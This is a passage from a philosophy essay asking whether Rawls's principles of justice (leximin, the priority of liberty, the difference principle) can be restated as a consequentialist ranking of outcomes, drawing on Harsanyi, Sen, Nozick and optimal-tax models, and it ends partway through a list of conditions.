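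*A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (Maskin 1978) shows that if the planner can compare both people's levels of well-being and their gains and losses, the sum is the only rule that meets the shared conditions and is also continuous. One of the shared conditions is that people whom a choice does not affect should not influence it. Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in people's levels do not make the ranking jump. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (10, 40) above (9.999, 8,000) but below (10, 8,000). With full information, the consequentialist therefore has to choose between Hammond equity and continuity. Maskin's result also assumes that the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Without that assumption, sums that give extra weight to the worse off can also be continuous and meet the shared conditions.

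These results hold whatever the numbers measure, so a consequentialist can apply them to primary goods as well as to well-being.

### Adding risk

Suppose two people can either have 4 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 2. Leximin over outcomes ranks the certain option higher, because somebody will end up with 2 whichever way the coin lands. But each person's expected amount from the coin toss is 6, the average of 10 and 2, and both may prefer it.

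The consequentialist could instead apply leximin to people's expectations. She would then toss the coin, since (6, 6) is better than (4, 4). But the only possible results are (10, 2) and (2, 10), and she ranks both of these outcomes below (4, 4), so she would be choosing an option that she knows will turn out worse.

This is a simple case of a conflict that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, helped to make precise. His aggregation theorem, as Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it, has three premises:

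- For each person, the ranking of risky options by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory. This means that we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, and rank risky options by their average utility, weighted by probability.
- The ranking of risky options by how good they are overall also follows expected utility theory.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everybody, given the risks, then it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this condition ex ante Pareto.

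From these premises it follows that we can write the overall value of a risky option p as

V(p) = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) uᵢ(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ(x) is the utility of x for person i on a suitably chosen scale. The best option is therefore the one with the highest expected sum of utilities. Earlier utilitarians had said little about why one should add at all, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. (Harsanyi also argued for the sum from the choice of someone with an equal chance of being anybody.)

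Someone who accepts leximin over outcomes cannot fully accept expected utility theory for the overall ranking if prospects vary continuously, because the theory requires a number for every outcome and leximin cannot then be represented by numbers. But giving up the numbers does not resolve the coin toss case. There, ex ante Pareto conflicts with a much weaker principle than expected utility theory, namely that an option is worse if all its possible results are worse. She has to reject one of these two principles.

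Ex ante Pareto seems the better one to give up. Greaves lists several reasons philosophers and economists have offered for doubting it, including that it fits badly with the view that equality is valuable in itself. The planner can also say that nobody will actually get 6. One person will get 2, and if the planner knew who that was, she would choose the certain option, whoever it was. It would be odd for her to choose differently just because she does not know the name. Still, she has to refuse two people a coin toss they both want, for the sake of whichever of them would lose.

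As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, Sen accepted the mathematics of the aggregation theorem but thought it was "primarily a representation theorem", which shows how to write the overall ranking but does not defend utilitarianism. The utilities come from rankings of risky options and may not measure how well off people are. If the numbers in the example measure well-being, a sufficiently cautious person might prefer a certain 4 to the coin toss, and the conflict would disappear. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before expected utility theory, and calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". This dispute matters less for leximin than for utilitarianism, because leximin would also choose a certain 2.01 for each person over a coin toss between a million and 2, and hardly anybody is that cautious.

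The priority of liberty makes risk even harder to deal with. If no economic gain can justify a loss of liberty, the natural rule under uncertainty is to minimize the chance of losing liberty and consider the economy only to break ties. This rule would forbid a reform that doubled everyone's income but raised the chance of dictatorship by one in a billion. Real policies very rarely tie exactly, so the difference principle would almost never decide anything. The consequentialist could ignore very small risks, but then she would have to say how small, and a long series of risks that are each small enough to ignore can add up to a large one.

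### Can any moral theory be turned into a ranking?

The three-step ranking is an example of "consequentializing", which means ranking outcomes so that the acts a theory permits are always those with the highest-ranked outcomes. The philosopher James Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to take the features of an action that are relevant under the theory "and build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, its badness gets lexical priority. Dreier and the philosopher Douglas Portmore hold that every remotely plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart of this kind.

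Some theories require a ranking that differs from one agent to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who must not break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises are worse than one, so an impersonal ranking wrongly favors Abe breaking his. Portmore's solution is that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank breaking his own as worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs.

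The same approach could apply to the government that might imprison a dissident to prevent a coup. The government would rank one wrongful imprisonment by its own officials as worse than five by the coup's leaders. But this is not the impersonal ranking Scheffler had in mind, and it is unclear what "better" means in it. The outcome with five prisoners is not better overall, and it may not be better for the government either. The philosopher Mark Schroeder writes that he understands "good" and "good for" somebody, but gets lost at "good relative to" somebody.

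Brown shows that some theories have no consequentialist counterpart that uses the same ranking for everyone. To have one, a theory must meet three conditions. The outcomes it is right to produce must not depend on who is choosing. Every choice must include at least one right option. And if X is right and Y is wrong in one choice, Y must never be right in another choice where X is available. A theory that forbids people to violate a right even to prevent more violations by others fails the first condition, and a theory whose absolute prohibitions can clash fails the second.

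For the third condition, Brown uses a theory that permits any option with at least 80 percent as much total well-being as the best one available. If the options have totals of 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the cutoff falls to 80. The option with 80 is then right even though the option with 100 is still available, so no single ranking gives both results.

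Rawls's requirement of adequate liberties does not cause this problem as long as the standard of adequacy is fixed, because an adequate constitution then remains adequate even when a better one is available. As standards for the basic structure, his principles seem to meet the other two conditions as well, unless the priority of liberty forbids a government from violating one person's liberty to protect other people's.

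But meeting Brown's conditions is not enough to make Rawls a consequentialist in any interesting sense. The definition is deliberately generous, and "the good" in it just means whatever we ought to maximize. Hurley (2013), in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, argues that consequentializing by itself gives no support to consequentialism. Somebody could decide which acts are right, rank their outcomes in the same order, and then say that right acts have the best outcomes. The ranking would be "an explanatory fifth wheel". Hurley adds that the method works equally well in reverse, since a deontologist can take whatever makes outcomes better and say that it makes actions better.

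Consequentializers have different aims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and triviality does not trouble all of them. Dreier is content to conclude that the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own nonconsequentialist theory only to extend it to cases of uncertainty with the tools of decision theory. (These tools work best with a numerical scale, so they would be of less use for a lexical ranking like Rawls's.)

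Portmore's *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, in Daily Nous, is more ambitious. Portmore finds it compelling that a moral theory should first rank the possible worlds people could bring about and then require them to bring about the highest-ranked one. For this to explain anything, the ranking cannot simply be copied from the theory it is meant to match. Portmore therefore starts from judgments about which outcomes people ought to prefer, compares them with judgments about which acts are right, and revises both until they fit together.

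This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it may not lead to Rawls's principles. Many people who compare A and B as outcomes will prefer A because its worse-off group has more, and Hammond equity gives them a general reason. Fewer will agree that C, where a religion is banned, would still be worse than A however rich everyone in C became, including that religion's members. Anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity support only the third step of the ranking, so the consequentialist still needs her own reason for putting liberty and opportunity before it.

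## What happens to the priority of liberty if liberty becomes a goal?

A consequentialist might put liberty first because she thinks it a greater good than any amount of income. She would then want society to produce as much liberty as possible. But one can value something without trying to produce the most of it. A government that *promotes* press freedom does whatever will leave the press freest overall, which could include closing a newspaper that is campaigning successfully for censorship. If the government instead *respects* press freedom, it will not close the newspaper, even if doing so would leave the press freer. Consequentialists are committed to promoting whatever they count as good, so it matters whether Rawls's priority of liberty requires promoting liberty or respecting it.

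Rawls's 1971 wording suggests that liberty is something to promote. "Liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty", he wrote, and a less extensive liberty "must strengthen the total system of liberty shared by all". Scanlon, in *Rawls' Theory of Justice*, mentions two restrictions that Rawls thought this rule allowed. A bill of rights limits what a majority may vote for, which protects other liberties. Rules of order limit when people may speak, so that everyone can be heard. In both cases people give up some liberty and get more of it, or a better kind, in return.

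Another clause of the same rule fits this reading badly. It allows some citizens less liberty than others only if the inequality is acceptable to those with less. Someone who wanted only to maximize liberty would have no reason to add this condition. Even if taking the vote from 1 percent of citizens made the other 99 percent much freer, Rawls would still ask whether the 1 percent could accept it.

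### Violating one person's liberty to protect five

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the contrast its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", the goal is to minimize rights violations, weighted by their seriousness. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime will kill people and burn part of a town unless somebody is punished. An official could frame a man he knows to be innocent. This would violate one person's rights but prevent the violation of many people's, so a utilitarian of rights should do it. Nozick thought framing the man would be wrong, because he treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing rights violations.

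Suppose a government could imprison one innocent dissident to stop a coup's leaders from imprisoning five people. Counting violations favors imprisoning the dissident. Caring about distribution does not change this. If we apply leximin to people's liberties, the worst-off person is in prison either way, so we compare the second-worst-off. That person is free if the government imprisons the dissident and in prison if it doesn't, so leximin also favors imprisoning the dissident. A pass-or-fail test of equal liberty gives an even odder result. Both outcomes fail the test, so they tie, and the government should choose between them on economic grounds.

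Rawls's rule seems to give a different answer. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), Rawls explains that a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, and that it must secure the resulting scheme "equally for all citizens". The rule lets a society exchange one kind of liberty for another on everybody's behalf. Under rules of order, for example, each citizen loses the chance to interrupt and gains the chance to finish a sentence. Imprisoning the dissident, by contrast, exchanges one person's liberty for other people's. Rawls's principles govern institutions, whereas Nozick's constraints apply to everyone, but both seem to forbid the imprisonment.

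The consequentialist can reply that a constitution should not let officials imprison innocent people whenever they expect a coup, because officials would soon expect coups without good reason. This is probably true, and it may be all she needs for choosing a constitution. But her prohibition then depends on how often officials would abuse the power, and it is hard to believe that Rawls's prohibition does.

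### Can we measure how much liberty there is?

In a 1973 article on Rawls, H. L. A. Hart raised a more basic problem. Liberties conflict, and we need some way to compare them to say which of two systems has more liberty. Suppose a two-hour town meeting gives twelve speakers ten minutes each. Nobody may now speak for an hour or interrupt. The rules add prohibitions without adding any speech. Hart argued that such rules secure a more valuable liberty, not a more extensive one, and that extent cannot tell us which liberties are more valuable. Rawls conceded that "greatest extent" works only in "the simplest and least significant cases". He had also suggested adjusting liberties to suit the rational interests of a representative citizen, but Hart complained that Rawls had not said clearly enough what those interests were.

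Some acceptable restrictions do not seem to protect liberty at all. Scanlon mentions limits on sound trucks and posters, which protect people's sleep and the appearance of public buildings. One could say that a good night's sleep makes a person's liberties worth more. But nearly everything affects the worth of liberty, including money, so a rule that allowed restrictions for this reason would give liberty little protection.

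When Rawls replaced the "most extensive" scheme of liberties with a "fully adequate" one, he explained what the liberties had to be adequate for. Citizens have two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice, and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. The political liberties and freedom of thought let people use their sense of justice to judge their society's institutions. Freedom of conscience and association let them work out how to live. A particular liberty is more significant the more these activities depend on it. Libel of a private person gets no special protection because it contributes nothing to public judgment of institutions. Advocating revolution is protected unless it becomes incitement to immediate violence. Rawls also distinguishes restricting a liberty from regulating it, and rules about time and place, such as a ban on sound trucks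 at night, can count as regulation.

Rawls insists that this scheme is "not drawn up so as to maximize anything", including the moral powers themselves. He argues that we cannot maximize two powers at once, and that it is unclear what maximizing even one would mean. Counting how often people deliberately affirm their view of the good life would be absurd. It would be "madness" to multiply the occasions that call for just actions in order to have more just actions. Exercising the moral powers is also not the only good thing for people, since they have religions, attachments and causes of their own.

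These are good arguments against maximizing a quantity, but a consequentialist only needs to rank outcomes. Rawls notes that someone who weighs several independent principles by judgment could still have a utility function.

The revised principle is in one way easier to read as a goal, because "every citizen has a fully adequate scheme of liberties" describes a state of affairs that a government could aim at, which "the most liberty" hardly does. But a government that treats this as a goal and cannot achieve it for everybody will presumably achieve it for as many people as it can, and so will imprison the dissident. Rawls's revision answers much of Hart's criticism, but it does not by itself settle whether a government should promote liberty or respect it.

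### Sen's goal rights

Amartya Sen gave the most careful consequentialist answer to Nozick in his 1982 article *Rights and Agency*. He gave up welfarism but kept consequentialism. In what he called a goal rights system, fulfilling rights makes a state of affairs better and violating them makes it worse. People choose actions by their consequences, including those for rights. The system need not simply minimize violations, because other goals count too.

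In one of Sen's examples, a racist gang plans to beat up Ali, a London shopkeeper. Ali's friend Donna can find out where to warn him only by breaking into the room of another man, Charles, and looking through his papers. If the gang is large and enjoys violence enough, the beating might increase total well-being. A strict constraint against violating people's privacy forbids Donna to break in. In a goal rights system, the gang's enjoyment does not cancel the violation of Ali's right, and preventing the beating can justify the lesser violation of Charles's right. Most people would agree with both judgments.

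This side of Sen's theory suits Rawls quite well. Rawls's first principle requires more of a government than leaving people alone. It includes the "fair value" of the political liberties, which means that rich and poor citizens should have roughly equal chances to hold office and influence decisions. Rawls thinks society must pay much of the cost of the political process to achieve this. Fair value is therefore something a government has to bring about, and a list of things the government may not do would leave it out.

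The dissident is a harder case. If every wrongful imprisonment is equally bad, a goal rights system favors imprisoning the one to save the five. The consequentialist could instead count an imprisonment by the government as, say, six times as bad as one by a private gang. She would then refuse to imprison the one, because 6 is worse than 5, though she would give in if the coup's leaders were going to imprison seven. But the coup's leaders will be the government by the time they imprison anybody, so their five imprisonments will count for 30. To get the result she wants, she has to give extra weight to violations by the present government, and only when the present government is doing the ranking.

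Like Portmore's rankings, this one differs from one agent to another. Sen, who calls this "evaluator relativity", takes it seriously and compares such rankings to judgments of beauty. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgments can be objective. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, finds the comparison unpersuasive. Everest looks different from the two places because different patterns of light reach the eye. Suppose Jones's son breaks his leg, and Jones calls it terrible while Smith calls it merely a shame. This case has nothing that corresponds to the different patterns of light. We can easily understand that Jones ought to *care* more than Smith, but this is not obviously the same as the broken leg being worse from Jones's position.

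Regan also argues that these rankings cannot explain why actions are right. A citizen who watches the government refuse to imprison the dissident, for example, ranks five imprisonments as worse than one, so she has to say that the government acted rightly but produced the worse outcome. She can explain why it acted rightly only by saying that the outcome was better from the government's point of view. But if she thinks her own ranking is simply correct, she must think the government's is mistaken, and she can't use an evaluation she rejects to explain why its action was right. Regan argues that other interpretations of evaluator relativity do no better.

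*Values, Reasons and Perspectives* (Thomas 1997) keeps Sen's idea but moves it from the theory of value to the theory of practical reasoning. It supports Thomas Nagel's suggestion that moral constraints are closely connected with the relation between agent and victim. On this view, the outcome with five prisoners can be worse regardless of who evaluates it, and the government can still have a decisive reason not to do this to the dissident. This seems more believable to me than the claim that the five imprisonments are better from some point of view, but it is no longer consequentialism.

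A consequentialist who wants a single ranking for everybody should therefore probably admit that imprisoning the dissident can produce the better outcome. She then has to argue that a good constitution would not let officials act on such calculations.

### Would the economy ever get a turn?

If liberty is a goal with lexical priority, even a tiny gain in its security, such as removing a one-in-a-billion risk of dictatorship, outweighs any gain in income. The difference principle then almost never determines which policy to choose. A rich country with honest elections would have to keep hiring election observers as long as doing so reduced the risk of fraud at all.

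A constraint is easier to rank first than a goal, because a government that violates nobody's liberties has fully complied with the constraint and can turn to other matters. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says more generally that a lexical order works only if the earlier principles make limited and definite demands, which a society can meet.

Rawls's notion of an adequate scheme of liberties helps here. Suppose we could measure the security of liberty from 0 to 100 and that 90 was adequate. Once the country reached 90, it could stop hiring observers and attend to its poorest citizens. But then a move from 89 to 90 would outweigh any gain in income, while a move from 90 to 100 would not outweigh even a small one. Such a sharp break needs justification. Rawls can say that below 90 some citizens cannot properly exercise their moral powers, though in practice this is likely to be a matter of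 degree. And a poor country that could only get from 60 to 61 would still have to put that improvement before feeding people.

Rawls avoids this last result by limiting the priority of liberty to reasonably favorable conditions. In worse conditions, as Scanlon explains, Rawls's "general conception" of justice applies, which treats liberty, income and the other primary goods together and requires equal shares unless an inequality benefits the least favored. In 1971 Rawls argued that people value liberty more and more, relative to other goods, as their most urgent needs are met. He later withdrew this argument, which would not have been enough to establish liberty's priority anyway, since a person can value liberty more and more and still be willing to exchange a little of it for a great deal of something else.

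Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, considers how wealthy a society must be before the priority of liberty applies. It might need only enough to run courts and a police force, or it might also need schools, media and leisure, so that people can seriously consider how to live. A still higher standard would add help in carrying out their plans, such as professional training, money to start businesses and grants for artists. Taylor chooses the middle level. This level determines when the priority of liberty begins for a poor country but not when the rich country should stop hiring observers, so the consequentialist also needs the threshold of adequacy.

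Scanlon suggests that a strong preference for liberty may not be the most important thing to establish, at least for thought and expression. He emphasizes the Principle of Limited Authority. Under this principle, governments have no authority to settle questions of religious, moral or philosophical doctrine, and so may not restrict an activity on the grounds that it spreads false beliefs. Two societies could both accept the principle and still differ widely in how much work they are willing to lose to religious holidays. The principle limits the reasons on which a government may act, and a government can comply with it completely. This makes it a good candidate for lexical priority, but it does not look much like a goal.

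### Does the priority need a Kantian idea of the person?

Even with suitable thresholds, the consequentialist still has to explain why liberty should have *lexical* priority and not just great weight. The political philosopher Brian Barry called Rawls's rule "outlandishly extreme", and Hart called it "dogmatic". Taylor thinks that most of Rawls's arguments for the rule commit an "Inference Fallacy", in which Rawls shows that the basic liberties serve some very important interest and then concludes that nothing else may ever outweigh them.

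For example, Rawls argues that equal liberties support citizens' self-respect, because having a lower public status than others is humiliating. Taylor agrees, but a very small restriction that applies equally to everyone gives nobody a lower status. Rawls also argues that people could not be relied on to keep an agreement that put their religion at risk. Taylor finds this convincing for believers who fear eternal damnation, and for people threatened with compulsory organ removal. The argument is weaker for freedom of speech, since stable democracies have quite different laws on libel, obscenity and incitement to race hatred, and their citizens evidently live with them.

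The argument Taylor defends starts by ranking people's interests. Free persons have a "highest-order interest" in being able to choose and revise their aims, and this interest has lexical priority over achieving the aims they happen to have. The basic liberties are necessary for choosing aims freely, while additional income, once a society is rich enough, mainly helps people achieve the aims they already have. Taylor justifies the ranking with Immanuel Kant's idea of autonomy, which Rawls drew on in *A Theory of Justice*. To sacrifice the capacity to choose one's aims would be to live by natural impulse, as other animals do. Taylor doubts that any utilitarian could accept this, except possibly John Stuart Mill in some moods.

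He seems right that well-being alone cannot support the priority. Suppose a minor restriction on liberty lowers each citizen's well-being by one unit, and the resulting economic growth raises it by two. Everyone is better off, but Rawls still forbids the exchange, and he says explicitly that the prohibition holds when the people who gain are "the same persons whose liberties are limited or denied". To agree with him, someone who judges outcomes by well-being would have to say that an outcome can be worse even though it is better for everybody, and she has no grounds for saying so. Taylor allows that liberal utilitarians might support an absolute constitutional protection as "second-best", if they thought legislatures would otherwise erode people's liberties. Their support would last only as long as they believed this.

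But a consequentialist need not be a welfarist, and Taylor's argument is useful to one who isn't. He regards the liberties as means to the highest-order interest. If a society is too poor for people to form serious plans, and restricting liberties is the best way to change this, he would suspend the priority for a time. Insisting on it in that case, he says, would "fetishize the basic liberties". The consequentialist could therefore say that an outcome is better the more fully people can choose and revise their aims, and that income matters only after that. She would then have a reason for putting liberty first that isn't simply copied from Rawls's principles.

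It would not give her everything she wants. Taylor concedes that the argument may not cover the right to vote, which helps to protect the other liberties but may not be strictly necessary for them. Money also still matters. Even in a rich country, smaller classes and shorter working hours would probably help people think about how to live, and some restrictions on speech would hardly affect their ability to do so. Taylor assumes that a society can fully satisfy the highest-order interest at his middle level of wealth. If it cannot, smaller classes may sometimes serve that interest better than the liberty does. The consequentialist also still has to weigh five people losing the ability to direct their own lives against one person losing it. Kant's idea of the person is awkward to rely on here, because Nozick appealed to Kant too, basing his side constraints on the principle that people are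 ends and not merely means.

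## How far does the difference principle conflict with aggregate welfare?

A consequentialist who ranks economies by leximin will sometimes have to choose the society with less total well-being. How often this happens, and how much well-being is lost, depends on which distributions real institutions can produce. Rawls drew a diagram of these distributions in *Justice as Fairness*.

Rawls imagines two groups, the more and the less advantaged, who produce goods together. A curve shows how much income and wealth each group can expect over a lifetime as pay scales change. It begins at equal division. Higher pay for some people then covers the cost of their training and encourages them to take responsible jobs, so there is more to share and both groups gain. Eventually, further increases at the top leave the less advantaged with less. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and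 the Difference Principle*, interprets the same curve in terms of taxes. At equal division the state taxes away every difference in earnings, and taxes on high earners fall along the curve.

Societies A and B could both lie on such a curve, if we treat their numbers for the moment as incomes and not as levels of well-being. With invented numbers for two more points, the curve might look like this:

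| Point on the curve | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Best for the worse-off group (Society A) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Highest sum (Society B) | 9 | 80 | 89 |
| Best for the better-off group | 6 | 82 | 88 |

Rawls names the third point, B, after Bentham and calls the last one the "feudal point". He calls the stretch from A to the feudal point the "conflict segment", where one group can gain only if the other loses. But the difference principle and the sum of incomes conflict only between A and B. Before A, both groups gain, so moving on is better by both standards. After B, the worse-off group loses more than the better-off group gains, so moving back is better by both standards.

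Rawls argues that society should stop at A, because everyone gains up to that point and any further step benefits one group at the other's expense. Otsuka objects that this gives too much importance to the order in which we consider the points. We could just as well compare equal division directly with B, where both groups also have more than 4. If we then start from B, it is the move to A that makes one group worse off. Nothing about high tax rates makes them the natural place to begin. (Otsuka thinks that a more personal idea of reciprocity can still justify the difference principle.)

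The consequentialist avoids this difficulty because she compares A and B directly as outcomes. She still needs a reason to rank A higher, such as Hammond equity, which gives priority to the worse-off person in any conflict between two people.

### When the conflict is smaller

Utilitarians add up well-being, not income, and an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Ball (1986), in *Economic Equality*, notes that the philosopher Richard Brandt used this fact and our ignorance of how much particular people benefit from money to argue that maximizing utility requires a substantially egalitarian distribution. A utilitarian would divide income equally if everyone benefited equally from money and nobody's work depended on pay, and accepts inequality only because incentives matter.

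How close a utilitarian comes to the difference principle depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Adding the logarithms of two incomes gives the logarithm of their product, so total well-being is highest where the product is highest. Rawls also marks this point on his curve, between A and B. A utilitarian with this view therefore stops closer to A than someone who simply adds up incomes. If she has to choose between A and B, however, she will still choose B, because the product is 400 in A and 720 in B. B remains very slightly better even if an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone with twice the income, but A is better if it is worth an eighth as much.

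In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes two conditions under which gains spread between classes. Under "chain connection", a benefit to people at the top that raises the lowest position also raises every position in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs help unskilled workers, they help semiskilled workers too. Under "close-knitness", no position can rise or fall without some change in all the others, especially the lowest.

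Suppose a trade policy changes the prospects of unskilled workers, semiskilled workers and owners from (10, 20, 40) to (11, 15, 60). The difference principle recommends the policy even though it makes the semiskilled workers worse off. Chain connection rules out cases like this one. Close-knitness rules out cases where the rich gain and the poor are unaffected, so leximin is never needed to break a tie. As Scanlon notes, Rawls first required inequalities to be "to everyone's advantage" and then interpreted this as the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If both conditions hold, the two wordings are nearly equivalent on the rising part of the curve. But chain connection does not cover changes that make the worst off worse off, and these are the changes that matter between A and B. Rawls does not make the difference principle depend on either condition.

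His separate answer to cases like A and B, where the curve falls very slowly after its peak, is that such a curve is very unlikely in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunity. Where many people can train for well-paid jobs, competition limits how far pay at the top can rise, unless, for example, doctors form an association that restricts entry to their profession. The state can also tax part of any large gain and give it to the worse-off group. If it could transfer just 2 of the 80 units in Society B this way, the result would be (11, 78), which the difference principle ranks above A and which has the same sum as B. This is plausible, but people may work less when the state taxes them more, so the answer depends partly on how strong that response is.

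### How much conflict remains?

Economists have a simple model for this question. Everyone pays the same share t of their earnings in tax, and the state returns the revenue as an equal grant to each person. The model needs two more numbers:

- e measures how strongly taxable income responds to taxes. If people keep 1 percent more of each dollar they earn, total taxable income rises by e percent.
- g is the average value of an extra unit of income, weighted by people's earnings. The ordinary average, in which everybody counts once, is set at 1. If we care more about people with low incomes, g is below 1, because most earnings go to people whose extra income we value less.

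Suppose the state raises the tax rate slightly, enough to collect one more unit per person if nobody changed their behavior. Taxpayers lose one unit on average, and this loss has a value of g. The grant rises by less than one unit, because people earn less and the state loses et/(1 − t) in revenue. What remains of the unit goes equally to everyone, so each part of it counts at its full value. At the best tax rate the gain equals the loss:

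1 − et/(1 − t) = g

Solving for t gives

t = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e)

If an extra unit is equally valuable whoever gets it, g is 1 and the best tax rate is zero. If only people without earnings count, g is 0 and the formula becomes 1/(1 + e). This rate raises the most revenue and so pays for the largest grant. In the lectures *Global Inequality and Growth*, Zucman calls it the optimum under Rawlsian preferences and points out that any higher rate is inefficient. Lowering a higher rate would increase both people's take-home pay and the grant. Rates above the Rawlsian optimum therefore correspond to the rising part of Rawls's curve, and the optimum corresponds to A.

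Estimates of e mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.4, and 0.25 is a reasonable middle value. With e at 0.25, the Rawlsian rate is 80 percent. A utilitarian who thinks that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income should use a g of about 0.6, given how unequal earnings are in the United States, and her rate is about 62 percent. (A fuller calculation, using the distribution of American earnings in 2010, gives 61 percent.)

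The difference between 80 and 62 percent is easier to judge from people's incomes. The following table assumes that average earnings would be 100 without tax, that e stays at 0.25, and that all the revenue goes into the grant.

| Person | Income with an 80% tax | Income with a 62% tax |
|---|---|---|
| No earnings | 53.5 | 48.7 |
| Half the average earnings | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| Average earnings | 66.9 | 78.5 |
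| Ten times the average earnings | 187.2 | 347.0 |

With the lower rate, people without earnings lose about 9 percent of their income, while the average income rises by about 17 percent. Even people who earn half the average have slightly more, though they work harder for it. The conflict is real but much milder than the one between A and B, where the worse-off group lost one unit while the better-off group gained forty.

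The model probably overstates the conflict between Rawls and the utilitarian. Rawls describes both of his groups as taking part in production, so his least advantaged are badly paid workers rather than people who earn nothing. If only workers with 30 percent of average earnings count, g is 0.3 and the best tax rate falls from 80 to 74 percent. The results also depend on e, which is uncertain. As e rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the rate that maximizes the grant falls from 91 to 71 percent, a range as wide as the gap between Rawls and the utilitarian. Both Rawls and the utilitarian would want higher taxes than most countries have, since overall tax rates are around 35 percent in the United States and 50 percent in a typical high-tax European country.

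### Harsanyi's hard cases

The economist John Harsanyi agreed that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism recommend much the same policies in most situations, but argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that utilitarianism gives the better answer where they differ.

In Harsanyi's first example, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover completely. The other is dying of cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. In the second example, a society can spend its spare resources either on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training someone with a severe mental disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces.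 Here too the difference principle favors the person who would benefit less.

Harsanyi finds it even more disturbing that the size of other people's losses never matters. Suppose one person in a country of fifty million is at welfare level 5 and everybody else is at 50. A new policy would raise that person to 5.001 and reduce everybody else to 6. Under leximin, the policy is better than the status quo, and it would still be better if the country had fifty billion people.

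Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, defended maximin as a standard for fair distribution. He replied to the examples that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", as Harsanyi quotes him in a postscript. It does not govern how doctors treat patients or how universities treat students.

Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A country has to decide whether its health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. It faces similar decisions about spending on education. Harsanyi asked whether Rawls seriously believed that different moral principles applied above a certain number of people.

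This question misunderstands Rawls, who was writing about the basic structure of society, not about numbers of people. The difference principle also compares classes by their income and wealth, and health is not on Rawls's list of primary goods, so a dying millionaire does not count as one of the least advantaged. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, likewise describes absolute priority for the worst off in health care as only loosely Rawlsian. But Harsanyi's larger examples still have some force, because how a country pays for its hospitals and schools surely belongs to the basic structure, and a measure that ignores illness omits most of what matters to patients.

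A consequentialist can use part of Rawls's reply by asking which rule for allocating medicine gives the poorest class the best lifetime prospects. Members of that class may get pneumonia or cancer, and they can expect to live longer if hospitals give scarce drugs to whoever would benefit most. That rule could therefore be best for the worst-off class even though it is bad for the worst-off patient. This argument works only if she ranks institutions by people's prospects. If she instead applies leximin to how each person's life actually turns out, and includes health in her measure, she has to help the cancer patient first.

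Rawls can say that the ranking does not apply to doctors because he regards his principles as terms of cooperation between citizens. A consequentialist who adopts his ranking would find this harder to claim. If (10, 40) is a better outcome than (9, 80) when a constitution produces it, it is presumably also better when a doctor does. She would need a reason to exempt doctors that does not depend on a difference in outcomes.

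Another of Harsanyi's examples, how much a society should save for future generations, is "macro" by any standard. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey showed that utilitarianism might require a society to save much more than half of its national income, because so many later people would benefit. The difference principle seems to require no net saving, because technological progress will probably make later generations richer anyway, so saving takes from the poor and gives to the rich. Both answers look wrong. Rawls does not apply the difference principle to saving. He assumes instead that people in the original position care about their descendants, an assumption Harsanyi considers ad hoc.

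Harsanyi thinks utilitarians can reach a sensible rate of saving because Ramsey's calculations exaggerate the benefits to later generations. For instance, countries that spent heavily on canals just before the railways arrived got little lasting use from them. A consequentialist who applies leximin to everyone who will ever live can't use this argument, since the size of the benefits to richer people doesn't matter to her. She needs a separate principle for saving, as Rawls does.

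### The dilemma about small gains and large numbers

Many people will want a compromise. They would not impose a large loss on the worst-off person so that millions of rich people can each gain a trifle. But they would not make those millions much poorer to give the worst-off person a trifle either. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed that it is surprisingly difficult to hold both views. The result, in Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, concerns any ranking of outcomes that depends only on how well off people are. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, restates its conditions, which in plain language are:

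- Transitivity, in the same sense as before.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone is better off in X than in Y, then X is better.
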